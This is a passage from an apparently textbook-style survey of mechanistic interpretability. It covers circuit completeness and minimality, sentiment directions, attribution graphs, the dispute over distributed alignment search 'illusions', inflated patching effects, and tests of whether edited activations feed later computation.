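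A circuit has *minimality* if it contains no unnecessary nodes. To pass this test, each node must make a difference once some set of other nodes is gone. Removing one node at a time is too crude a test because, in a redundant circuit, no single removal does any damage. In the example, every node of $C_1$ matters once $C_2$ is removed.

The indirect-object circuit had mixed results on these tests. Every head passed the minimality test, although some changed the logit difference by only about 1 per cent of its original value. Nobody can check completeness for every subset, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads gave small differences, but a search for the worst case found differences of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original score. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness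 gap was only 0.1, but it did much worse on completeness when they removed random subsets or whole groups.

The circuit also suggested how to make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate of wrong answers from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent, so the longer prompt did not explain the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

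### Sentiment as a direction inside a circuit

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, first found a direction for sentiment and then looked for the circuit involving it. Their basic prompts were short positive and negative film reviews, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". They used five methods to find a direction that separates positive from negative words, including the difference in means and distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the desired way. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another and close to zero with a random direction.

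The team tested how much the direction matters on ordinary text, using real film reviews and Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They kept only reviews that contained a comma and were classified correctly by the model, so accuracy started at 100 per cent.

| Intervention | Fall in logit difference | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the sentiment direction at every token | 71% | 38% |
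| Remove random directions at every token | under 1% | under 1% |
| Remove the sentiment direction at commas only | 18% | 18% |
| Replace the whole activation at commas with the average comma activation | 17% | 19% |

Guessing between two labels would give 50 per cent accuracy, so removing the direction everywhere eliminated 38 of the model's 50 points above chance. Removing it only at the commas, which have no sentiment of their own, caused nearly half of that loss. In the last row, replacing the entire activation at the commas lowered accuracy hardly more than removing the one direction there, which suggests that sentiment is most of what the model uses from the commas in this task.

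Tigges and colleagues call this the summarization motif, in which the model collects the sentiment of a phrase at a neutral token and reads it from there later. In another test, Pythia had to predict how a character who loves or hates parties would feel about a gala. The team held attention patterns fixed, so that heads couldn't attend to other tokens instead, and patched in values from a prompt with the opposite preference. Patching the words before the commas lowered the logit difference by 38 per cent, patching only the commas lowered it by 37 per cent, and patching both lowered it by 75 per cent. The full stops at the ends of such phrases mattered more when more irrelevant text followed. Patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the words before them when no irrelevant text followed, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens did.

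These experiments show where the model stores sentiment. Tigges and colleagues used path patching on the film prompts in GPT-2 small to find what moves it there, and identified nine attention heads. Three of them attend from the second "movie" to the adjective and verb, and write sentiment at "movie". The other six act at the last token, where some read mainly from the adjective and verb and others from the summary at "movie". In Pythia, they found heads that read from the comma and write to the repeated mention of the character's name near the end.

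They could then measure how much of the circuit's signal runs along the direction. Patching the GPT-2 circuit at the adjective and verb positions, along the sentiment direction only, lowered the logit difference by 54.8 per cent and reversed the prediction 58.3 per cent of the time. Patching all directions at the same positions raised these figures to 75 and 97 per cent, so the sentiment direction carries most but not all of the signal.

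Tigges and colleagues also used the sentiment direction to find some of the operations. They looked for neurons whose output vectors lie along it and found one in layer 3 that responds to "hesitate" after a negation. In "I would not hesitate", a layer 1 head attends from "hesitate" back to "not" and contributes to the neuron's activation. This kind of mechanism may explain why the sentiment of a word like "doubt" in "Don't doubt it" starts out negative and becomes positive in later layers. They call these examples anecdotal, and they concentrated on heads rather than MLPs, so they know more about how the model moves sentiment than about how it computes it.

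### Attribution graphs

Heads and neurons are awkward to use as nodes because each one often does several unrelated jobs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), published by Anthropic in March 2025, describes a method that builds circuits from more specific parts. The method first trains a *replacement model*, in which a large set of artificial neurons called features replaces the original MLPs. The features are trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs with only a few active at a time. Many of them respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital" or a request that the model can't answer.

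Each feature reads the residual stream along one direction at its own layer. If the reading exceeds a threshold, the feature contributes vectors to the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones, so it has one reading direction and one or more writing directions. When the replacement model for an 18-layer model ran by itself, its most likely next token matched the original's in about half of the test cases.

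To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make two corrections. They copy the attention patterns (along with the factors that rescale the stream) from the original model's run, and they add error terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce. The outputs then match exactly. The result is an *attribution graph* for that prompt, whose nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. An edge from a source *s* to a target feature *t* has the value

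$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The incoming edges of a feature add up to its input before the threshold. If one source has activation 2 and a connection of 1.5, and another has activation 1 and a connection of −1, the target receives 3 − 1 = 2. Since the full graph can have millions of edges, a program prunes it to the most influential ones, and people group similar features by hand.

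Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to one stops there. On one obfuscated request for malware, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, and the team couldn't trace where the model's refusal came from.

A graph also can't show why the model attended to particular tokens, because the method copies attention patterns instead of explaining them. In Ameisen and colleagues' "Aunt Sally" example, the graph shows that "Sally" earlier in the text led to "Sally" in the output, but not that a head attended to it by matching "Aunt". The same problem would affect a graph of the indirect-object circuit, where the S-Inhibition Heads work by changing the Name Movers' attention.

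A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar to the model, which gave an apology instead of an answer. The graph contained a group of "can't answer" features, which received input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names further increased their activation. For Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball", and features for known people and known answers inhibited the "can't answer" features.

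According to this account, the model declines by default and answers when recognition switches the default off. Finding a direction wouldn't reveal which response is the default. Someone could compare activations for famous and invented names, and find that adding the difference makes the model answer and removing it makes the model decline. They would get the same results if the model answered by default and declined only when something marked a name as unfamiliar.

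These graphs describe the replacement model, which may reach the same output in a different way from the original. They are therefore hypotheses about the original model, and Lindsey and colleagues test them by changing features' contributions in it. Activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made Claude name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Inhibiting them in the Jordan prompt sometimes led to answers such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unfamiliar name" features for Michael Jordan wasn't enough to make Claude decline, and the researchers needed strong edits to get interesting effects. They conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism.

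The same features helped to explain a natural mistake. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, and inhibiting them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

Some confirmed effects are better evidence than others. The method holds activations at their edited values up to a chosen layer, so features before that layer change as the graph predicts whether or not the graph is right. Effects on the model's output don't have this problem, and Lindsey and colleagues give them the most weight. In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating it in the original model. Predictions got much worse over many layers.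 Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also published a graph for the refusal of a harmful request.

### Directions as the parts of a circuit

Another approach divides the model's existing components into directions without training a replacement. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, use singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing any matrix as a sum of simple parts. Applied to the OV matrix of a head, and leaving out constant terms, it gives

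$$h\,W_{OV} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (h \cdot p_k)\, q_k$$

Each part measures how far *h* points along a direction $p_k$, scales the result by $\sigma_k$, and writes it along another direction $q_k$. If $p_1$ = (1, 0), $q_1$ = (0, 1) and $\sigma_1$ = 3, then for *h* = (2, 5) the first part measures 2 and writes (0, 6). A head in GPT-2 small has about 64 such parts, and a circuit can include only some of them.

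Ahmad and colleagues choose by giving each part a weight between 0 and 1. A part with weight 1 works normally, and a part with weight 0 receives its input from a corrupted prompt. Training makes as many weights as possible small while keeping the output close to the original model's. On the indirect-object task, only a few directions in the Name Mover Heads mattered much. The researchers argue that a single head performs several overlapping functions along different directions. In a pronoun task, rescaling certain directions changed the model's preference between "he" and "she".

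This brings directions and circuits closer together, because each part specifies an operation as well as a direction. But the decomposition always returns perpendicular directions, so if a head had two functions that wrote along overlapping directions, the method could split them up wrongly. The training also selects parts that reproduce the output, so its success is evidence of faithfulness more than of completeness. Ahmad and colleagues also found some of the directions hard to interpret.

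*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) uses a related method to study the edges, or connections between heads. It takes a head that attends strongly from one token to another, finds the small subspaces responsible, and measures how much each earlier head wrote into them. On 256 indirect-object prompts, only a few earlier heads contributed much at each step, and the connections agreed with those already known. Here the directions identify the signals passed between heads, including those that control attention, which attribution graphs leave out.

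Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, argue that steering a model and finding its circuits are two uses of the same directions. They run two possible answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome", through the model separately and take the difference between their activations. They then score components by how closely their outputs align with this difference on contrasting prompts. They report that this recovers circuits about as well as gradient-based methods, and that related directions can steer the emotion of a text.

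Finding the circuit takes more than the answer direction. Saurez and colleagues also measure every component's output and use the model's weights to trace connections between components. They look only at the last token position to keep the procedure simple. In the indirect-object task, this leaves out the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads, which operate at the second "John".

### When the whole signal passes through one dimension

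A circuit might send everything through a single direction *v*. A researcher who knows *v* can then rank possible writers by the dot product of their outputs with *v*, much as Tigges and colleagues found neurons that write sentiment. If three components write 4, 2 and −1 along *v*, for instance, the first is the natural place to start. The researcher can also rank later neurons as possible readers by the dot product of their input vectors with *v*.

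A researcher still can't tell from these numbers what the first component used to compute its 4, or whether a neuron that receives the signal affects the answer. In networks A and C from the earlier example, the whole decision passes through *d*, and *d* is part of the circuit in both. A researcher can tell the two networks apart only by examining the components that write to *d*.

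## When the direction found is not the one the model uses

Unlike *d* in those networks, a direction can change the output exactly as researchers expect even though the model does not use it on the prompts being studied. This is most likely when they search for a direction by its effect on the output.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), one of the methods Tigges and colleagues used to find sentiment directions, starts with a hypothesis that the model computes some variable, such as which of two names comes first in a sentence. For pairs of prompts that differ in the variable, the researcher works out what the model should answer to one prompt if the variable took its value from the other. Training then adjusts a direction, while the model's weights stay fixed, until patching along that direction produces those answers as often as possible. The procedure doesn't check how the patch produces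 the answers.

### A path that the model leaves idle

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a toy network to show what can go wrong. The network takes in a number *x*, holds three numbers, and outputs a weighted sum of them:

$$h = (h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output always equals *x* and comes entirely from $h_3$. The entry $h_1$ also holds *x* but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it *disconnected*. They call $h_2$ *dormant* because it is zero for every input, though a nonzero value would strongly affect the output.

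Suppose *x* = 1, and a researcher patches in values from a run with *x* = 3. Patching $h_3$ turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 0, 3), and the output becomes 3. Patching $h_1$ gives (3, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Patching $h_2$ changes nothing, because it is zero in both runs.

Now take the direction *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which lies halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The amount along *v* is 1/√2 in the original run and 3/√2 in the source run, so the patch adds √2 times *v*:

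$$(1, 0, 1) + \sqrt{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1, 0) = (2, 1, 1), \qquad y = 2 \cdot 1 + 1 = 3$$

The output is 3, as it was after patching $h_3$, but $h_3$ is still 1. The two runs differ along *v* only because $h_1$ differs. The patch spreads that difference over $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the new value in $h_2$ changes the output through a connection that contributes nothing to the output in any normal run. The same happens for every pair of inputs, so a researcher who looked only at outputs could not tell *v* from $h_3$.

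Language models can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of 768 dimensions. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations therefore have no effect on what the layer writes, although they can vary with the prompt, as $h_1$ does. The layer can also write along almost any direction in the stream, including ones it doesn't write along on a given task. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect to find misleading directions in most MLP layers that sit between two communicating components, even if the layer plays no part.

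### The test on indirect objects

Makelov and colleagues tested this on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, where the S-Inhibition Heads pass the position of the repeated name to the Name Mover Heads. Wang and colleagues report that one MLP layer between the two groups contributes little. Makelov's team used DAS to train one direction in that layer's neurons and another in the residual stream just after the layer, both at the last token. The test prompts used names, objects, places and templates that did not appear in training.

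They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names and measured how much the logit difference between the right and the wrong name fell. A fall of 100 per cent means the two names have equal logits on average, and a larger fall means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| What the team patched | Fall in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All the neurons of the MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
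| The trained direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that affects the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream after the layer | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of that direction that the Name Movers can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the entire MLP layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but patching a single direction inside the layer removed almost half of the model's preference for that name. Most of this effect disappeared when the team took out the disconnected part of the direction. That part alone can't change the output, so it must have served as $h_1$, supplying a difference between the two runs. The team even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, and that direction can't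 reflect anything the layer learned in training.

The direction in the residual stream has much better support. Makelov and colleagues separately calculated the direction that would most shift the Name Movers' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. They also found that the S-Inhibition Heads write along the DAS direction, so they had evidence about the components that write to it and those that read from it, as well as the effect of the patch. The architecture is another reason to trust the residual stream more, because everything that earlier components add at a token position passes through it, whereas a signal can bypass an MLP layer.

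Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP layer made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but patching the whole layer hardly affected the answer. This may help explain an earlier finding about ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to one MLP layer's output matrix. Hase and colleagues had found that ROME works even in layers where the model doesn't seem to store the fact, so a successful edit doesn't reveal where the fact was. Makelov and colleagues showed that in many middle layers, a ROME edit closely resembles an intervention along one direction, and that this intervention stops working without its disconnected part.

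### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called the MLP result an "interpretability illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, rejected both the term and much of the evidence.

They argue that the search for an MLP direction simply failed, because the direction it found flipped only 4.2 per cent of predictions in a model that gets 91.6 per cent of the prompts right. They also warn that the fall in logit difference can be misleading. If the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half, but the model's behaviour hardly changes. That is true, but GPT-2's logit difference on this task averages about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7 per cent divides the odds in favour of the right name by roughly five. Makelov and colleagues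 point out that several components share this signal in the real circuit, and that three components with an effect this large would be enough to change the answer.

Wu and colleagues do not dispute the experiments themselves. When they repeated the search, they flipped the answer as intended 70 per cent of the time in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP layer. They have a stronger objection to the experiment on facts, which is that Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction only had to produce one particular answer. In the version published at the ICLR conference, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) write that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset. Atticus Geiger is an author of both that version and the reply by Wu and colleagues.

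Wu and colleagues also argue that the test of removing the disconnected part would reject even $h_3$, the correct answer in the toy network. They calculate that patching along the part of $h_3$'s direction that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), keeps only 20 per cent of the effect. However, they put this vector into the patching formula without scaling it to length 1. With a unit vector, the patch turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 0.8, 1.4), and the output is 3, which is the full effect. The test therefore rejects neither $h_3$ nor *v*, whose effective parts are the same once scaled. It can't separate them because the toy network has only one output. Neither problem affects the GPT-2 result, since the MLP layer writes to 768 dimensions and Makelov and colleagues used unit vectors.

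The deeper disagreement is about how to divide up a network. In the toy network, we can replace $h_1$ and $h_2$ with two other perpendicular directions, *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2 and *u* = (1, −1, 0)/√2. The output is then a sum of three contributions:

$$y = \underbrace{x}_{\text{from } v} - \underbrace{x}_{\text{from } u} + \underbrace{x}_{\text{from } h_3}$$

The arithmetic allows this description as well as the other. In this one, *v* holds a real copy of *x* whose effect *u* normally cancels, and patching *v* alone stops the two from cancelling. Wu and colleagues regard this as a fact about distributed representations that a good method should be able to discover.

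Makelov and colleagues accept that they have no definition of a "true" explanation, but they think the cancelling description is less plausible for GPT-2. It would require strong signals that cancel almost exactly to be common, and to be present in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components. They also argue that heads and MLPs do different kinds of work, so it makes sense to consider an MLP layer's contribution as a whole.

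A claim about a circuit depends less on the choice of word than on what happens in an unedited run. In such a run, the MLP layer passes on almost nothing useful about the order of the names, so a circuit diagram that showed the signal travelling through it would be wrong for these prompts. The diagram might be right for other prompts, because a direction counts as dormant only relative to a set of prompts.

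### How a part can have more effect than the whole

Patching the well-supported direction in the residual stream lowered the logit difference by 140.7 per cent. Oddly, patching the whole stream, which includes that direction, lowered it by only 123.6 per cent.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let Δ be the difference between the source run's activation and the original run's, and let *w* be the gradient, which records how strongly the output responds to each number in the activation. To first order, meaning that the formula treats the output as a linear function of the activation, the effects of patching are

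$$\text{whole activation: } w \cdot \Delta \qquad\qquad \text{unit direction } d\text{: } (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

If we split the activation into components along perpendicular directions, the effects of patching each component add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. In the toy network, patching from *x* = 3 into *x* = 1 has an effect of 2 along *v*, −2 along *u* and 2 along $h_3$, which add up to 2. So the effect of one part can exceed the effect of the whole only if the effects of the remaining parts add up to a negative number.

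The remaining parts need not contain a rival mechanism. Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-number example with Δ = (1, 0) and *w* = (1, 1). The input changes only the first number, and patching the whole activation has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and *w* has an effect of 1.207, because it also changes the second number by 0.354, although that number is the same in both runs. Patching along the perpendicular direction moves the second number back by the same amount, so its effect is −0.207. If *w* is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5, as in Makelov and colleagues' illusion.

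For a single pair of prompts, the halfway direction always has the largest effect of any direction, and to first order this effect is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(w \cdot \Delta + \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert \Delta \rVert\right)$$

In the toy network, *w* = (0, 2, 1) and Δ = (2, 0, 2), so the largest effect is about 4.2. Patching along the direction that produces this effect, from a run with *x* = 3, would make the network output about 5.2, even though the source run outputs 3.

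DAS usually trains with cross-entropy loss, which falls as the source prompt's answer becomes more probable. It keeps falling even when the patch moves the output further than the source run would. Training therefore favours directions between Δ and *w* over the direction in which the activation changes.

### Changing only the training objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a DAS direction that Tigges and colleagues trained in Pythia-1.4b for their published research on sentiment. It scored 109.8 per cent, on a scale where copying the whole state at every position of the layer scores 100 per cent. Taken at face value, this score means that one direction carried more of the signal than the entire layer.

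This is not a very strong example. Tigges and colleagues' code trained the direction only at the adjective but patched it at every position, so the training never optimised the effect that the score measures. When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code, they got 114.7 per cent, with an uncertainty band from 85.0 to 137.4. The apparent excess over 100 per cent could be noise, since the band includes 100.

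Their own experiments provide much better evidence. They trained DAS directions in 14 models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on tasks such as grammatical agreement, sentiment and facts about cities. They began with the final activation at the last token, just before the model converts it into logits. Copying this whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the prompt, so the reference value is exact.

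The researchers found 1,124 cases in which some direction could significantly exceed the reference, and DAS with cross-entropy did so in 1,096 of them. The median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the reference, depending on the model. They then started from the same initial directions and changed only the loss, to one that penalises effects either above or below the reference. The median difference from the reference was then 3 per cent. Since the network, the prompts and the starting points were the same, most of the excess must have come from the cross-entropy loss.

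The same problem occurs at earlier layers, where researchers usually look for circuits. In six smaller models, cross-entropy DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. At 4,300 places, DAS had a significant effect although copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, which is the pattern Makelov and colleagues found in the MLP layer. Most of these effects were small; the median was 4 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole prompt.

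In a larger example, Qwen2.5-0.5B was given a film review containing the words "I cherished it". Copying the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 had 9 per cent of the effect of replacing the prompt, while patching only along the DAS direction had 86 per cent. When the researchers held later attention patterns at their original values, the effect of the DAS patch also fell to 9 per cent. The DAS patch had worked mainly by increasing the last token's attention to the verb, which copying the whole activation didn't do.

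At these earlier layers, whether the penalty works depends on its target. It produced almost as much excess as cross-entropy when the target was the effect of replacing the whole prompt. When the target was instead the effect of copying the whole state at the same place, the penalty brought the direction's effect close to the target.

Ranking methods by the size of their effects rewards a method for exceeding what the network does. CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods this way, gives DAS a median score two to three times that of copying the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz found a code error that affects 19 of the benchmark's 29 tasks, but DAS also came out ahead in all 90 results for the other ten.

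### A check on learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend that researchers report three things alongside any learned effect:

1. The effect of copying the whole state at the same place, with an uncertainty interval. They measure it both alone and in combination with one other place in the layer, in case the two only work together.
2. The ratio of the direction's effect to that reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, the researcher should attribute the excess to the choice of direction and not count it as stronger evidence.
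3. Any case where the direction has an effect and the whole state doesn't. Such an effect is not evidence that the network uses that place.

They also suggest repeating the patch with attention held fixed, as in the film review. The whole check takes at most five runs of the model per pair of prompts and needs no training.

This comparison would have flagged the MLP direction, whose effect was 46.7 per cent, compared with −8 per cent for the whole layer. But it measures only the size of an effect, and the wrong direction can have an effect of the right size. In the toy network, *v* has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass. A direction trained to match the whole-state effect will also tend to pass because of that training. The comparison would also flag the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated, because its effect is larger than that of the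 whole state, even though it has the best support of any direction in their experiments.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) instead changes the training so that patched activations stay closer to ones the network produces on its own. This change would count against *v* in the toy network, because no input produces the state (2, 1, 1), in which $h_2$ is not zero.

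### The right effect under the wrong name

A direction can also be part of the model's normal computation without representing the concept researchers name it after. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment*, presented at ICML in 2026, describes a possible case. The researchers used DAS on three chat models that had to judge whether arithmetic statements were correct. They found a subspace that seemed to represent "arithmetic truth", since intervening on it could turn the models' wrong judgements into right ones.

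The researchers then trained two probes on the subspace and tested them on new problems. The probe for whether the statement was true did no better than chance, while the probe for what the model was going to answer was right every time. They conclude that the subspace represents the model's leaning towards an answer, whether or not it is correct.

A subspace like this could be mistaken for one that represents truth. Suppose a model wrongly accepts 7 + 5 = 13. Patching in the value from a run where the model rejected a statement makes it reject this one too, which is correct. We would expect that change whether the subspace encodes truth or the model's verdict. The two interpretations lead to different predictions only on problems the model gets wrong. The probe results suggest that the new problems included many of these. If the model's answer can be read perfectly from the subspace, a probe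 for truth could do as well as the model just by using that answer, so a score at chance implies that the model was right only about half the time. On problems the model nearly always gets right, the two probes would have given almost the same results.

The models did better when prompted to reason step by step, and the researchers report that this worked by bypassing the subspace. If so, the models use the subspace when they answer immediately but can reach the correct answer without it.

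These are separate faults and need different tests. The MLP direction in GPT-2 has a reasonable label, because the value along it differs with the order of the names, but its pathway is at fault. One can detect this by comparing the direction with the whole layer and by looking for the components that write and read the signal. The arithmetic subspace has the wrong label, and finding the components that write and read it would not correct that. The label needs testing on prompts where its possible meanings would have different values. A direction may have both faults, particularly if DAS produced it.

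### Directions that nobody trained for effect

The difference in means is much less likely to pick out an idle pathway, because it is calculated from the activations alone, not from their effect on the output. An entry such as $h_2$ that has the same value on all the prompts contributes nothing to it. In the toy network, the difference in means between inputs of 3 and 1 is (2, 0, 2). Patching along it from *x* = 3 into *x* = 1 gives (3, 0, 3), exactly the network's state when *x* is 3. The direction does include $h_1$, which has no effect on the output, so it doesn't precisely match what the network uses. But if the concept affected only $h_1$, patching the direction would not change the output, and the researcher would notice.

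Tanyel and Ayvaz found the same in real models. Summed over the places they tested at earlier layers, the effect was 0.88 times that of copying the whole state for difference-in-means directions, 0.93 times for the average gradient, and 2.11 times for the direction halfway between these two. (They left out the indirect-object task here, because its groups of prompts don't determine the right answer.) The halfway direction wasn't trained, so a direction can be inflated without training, but the difference in means usually isn't inflated.

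This protection applies to patching, which moves the activation by an amount that the two prompts supply. Steering with a large multiple of the same direction can still push the model into a state it never normally reaches. Researchers can also reintroduce selection by computing many differences in means and keeping the one with the largest effect. Arditi and colleagues did something similar when they chose each model's refusal direction by how well removing it worked. But they chose from a limited set of candidates, which can inflate the measured effect much less than adjusting every number in a vector.

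Using the difference in means does not protect against a wrong label, and patches can also mislead when the direction mixes the concept with something else. In the earlier example, the first coordinate followed the concept, the second followed formality, and the direction was (0.6, 0.8). Two prompts with activations (1, 2) and (1, 7) differ only in formality. Patching the second prompt's component along this direction into the first gives (3.4, 5.2). The concept coordinate was 1 in both prompts but is now 3.4, so the output may change as if the concept were present.

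## Whether later computation uses the edited value

Even when an edit takes the model's normal route and has the right label, it may be unclear how later layers use it. Suppose a model keeps a running total of 5, reads "add 3", and answers 8. A researcher edits an activation and the answer becomes 9. The edit may have changed the stored total to 6 before the model added 3, or it may have left the total unchanged and made "9" a more likely output. To distinguish these, the researcher can keep the edit and change the instruction to "double it". The answer should be 12 if the total is now 6, but should still move towards 9 if the edit only favours "9".

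In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained language models on a task with a known update rule, edited the stored value, and checked whether the next step followed from the edited value. They also examined a popular kind of steering vector, mostly on tasks with no known update rule.

### A state whose hidden part depends on order

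In the task, the model reads a starting state and a list of moves, writes out the state after each move, and then gives the final state. Each of the eight states has a visible part, with four possible values, and a hidden bit. The visible part depends only on which moves have occurred. The hidden bit also depends on their order, so the model has to keep track of it step by step. (The name is slightly confusing, because the model prints both parts in its written trace.)

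One version uses the quaternions 1, *i*, *j*, *k* and their negatives, where *ij* = *k* but *ji* = −*k*. Each move multiplies the current state from the left. Starting at 1, the moves *i* and then *j* lead to *ji* = −*k*, while *j* and then *i* lead to *ij* = *k*. The visible part is *k* both times, but the hidden bit, the sign, differs. The other version uses the dihedral group, which also has eight elements. Its moves change the visible part in the same way, but the hidden bit follows a different rule.

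Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on each version. They then collected activations at layer 12, at the token where the model has just written the current hidden bit. For each visible value, they subtracted the average activation with one bit from the average with the other. These are differences in means between states that share everything except the bit. The leading directions among them span a subspace *U*, which the team calls the register. To flip the bit of a state *s*, they added

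$$\Pi_U\big(\mu(\tilde s) - \mu(s)\big)$$

to the activation. Here *μ*(*s*) is the average activation for *s*, $\tilde s$ is the state with the same visible part and the opposite bit, and $\Pi_U$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in *U*. They set the rank of the edit, meaning the number of dimensions in *U*, to 16, although one or two turned out to be enough. The written trace still showed the original bit.

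### Changing the next move

Suppose the trace shows *k* and the edit changes the internal state to −*k*. The rule then predicts these results:

| Next move | From the printed state, *k* | From the edited state, −*k* |
|---|---|---|
| *i* | −*j* | *j* |
| *j* | *i* | −*i* |

On new sequences, the next hidden bit followed from the edited state 80 per cent of the time in the quaternion task and 91 per cent in the dihedral task. With edits of the same rank in a random subspace, or perpendicular to the register, it did so only about 2 per cent of the time, because the model nearly always continued from the printed state. These controls are weaker evidence if they match the main edit only in rank. A random 16-dimensional subspace of a 3,584-dimensional stream captures only about 7 per cent of a vector's length, so the random-subspace edit could have failed simply because it was too small.

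A better control keeps the edited state and changes the next move. An edit that only pushed the output towards a plus sign would match the last column of the table for the move *i* but not for *j*. Shih and colleagues found that the model applied whichever move came next. It produced the bit that followed from the actual move more often than the bit that would have followed from the other move, by 57 percentage points in the quaternion task and 68 in the dihedral task.

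Copying an activation into another run could also copy the original run's answer. The model reads all the moves before it writes the trace, so its activation at the current state may already contain the next state. The team therefore copied in states whose original continuation conflicted with the new run's next move. For example, −*k* might come from a run where the next move was *j*, which leads to −*i*, and go into a run where the next move is *i*, which leads to *j*. The model followed the new run's move in 80 per cent of quaternion cases and 90 per cent of dihedral cases, and the old continuation in the rest. Mistral-7B, trained in the same way, also passed both controls.

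These results are strong evidence that later layers compute with the edited value, but they don't rule out that the edit reverses the result of the update instead of changing its input. Either kind of edit would pass these tests because, as the table shows, flipping the current hidden bit flips the next one whatever the move is, in both versions of the task. Testing a state with more than two values, like the running total, would distinguish the two possibilities.

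Shih and colleagues also let the model write its own trace, and kept the runs that were correct up to the edit. The final answer followed the edited state in 72 per cent of these runs in the quaternion task and 85 per cent in the dihedral task. But by then the model had usually written the altered states into its trace, so it could have read them from the text in later steps.

Only the model trained to write every intermediate state used the edited value to compute the next state. The original model remained at chance after the edit, as did a copy fine-tuned on the same sequences with only the final answers. A probe could read the current bit perfectly in all three models because the bit is printed at that token.

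### A compact value with a concentrated or spread-out circuit

Shih and colleagues disabled 38 candidate components one at a time to find the route from the register to the next state. Most were attention edges, meaning the attention in one layer from one token position to another. The researchers measured how much disabling each component reduced the model's preference for the edited state's continuation over the original one.

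In the quaternion task, disabling a single edge in layer 22 removed 94 per cent of the effect. This edge runs from the current hidden bit to the position where the model predicts the next state. Disabling any other candidate edge removed no more than 15 per cent. Restoring the first edge's contribution brought the effect back, and disabling the matching edge from the visible part changed almost nothing.

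The same edge was the strongest candidate in the dihedral task, but it carried only 24 per cent of the effect. A set of four edges, in layers 19, 22, 23 and 25, carried 68.7 per cent. The team chose this set on two samples of data and confirmed it on eight more, where a typical random set of four edges removed only about 7 per cent. Removing one component at a time can mislead. For example, disabling the layer 23 edge alone removed about 9 per cent of the effect, but disabling only the other three edges removed about 33 percentage points less than disabling all four.

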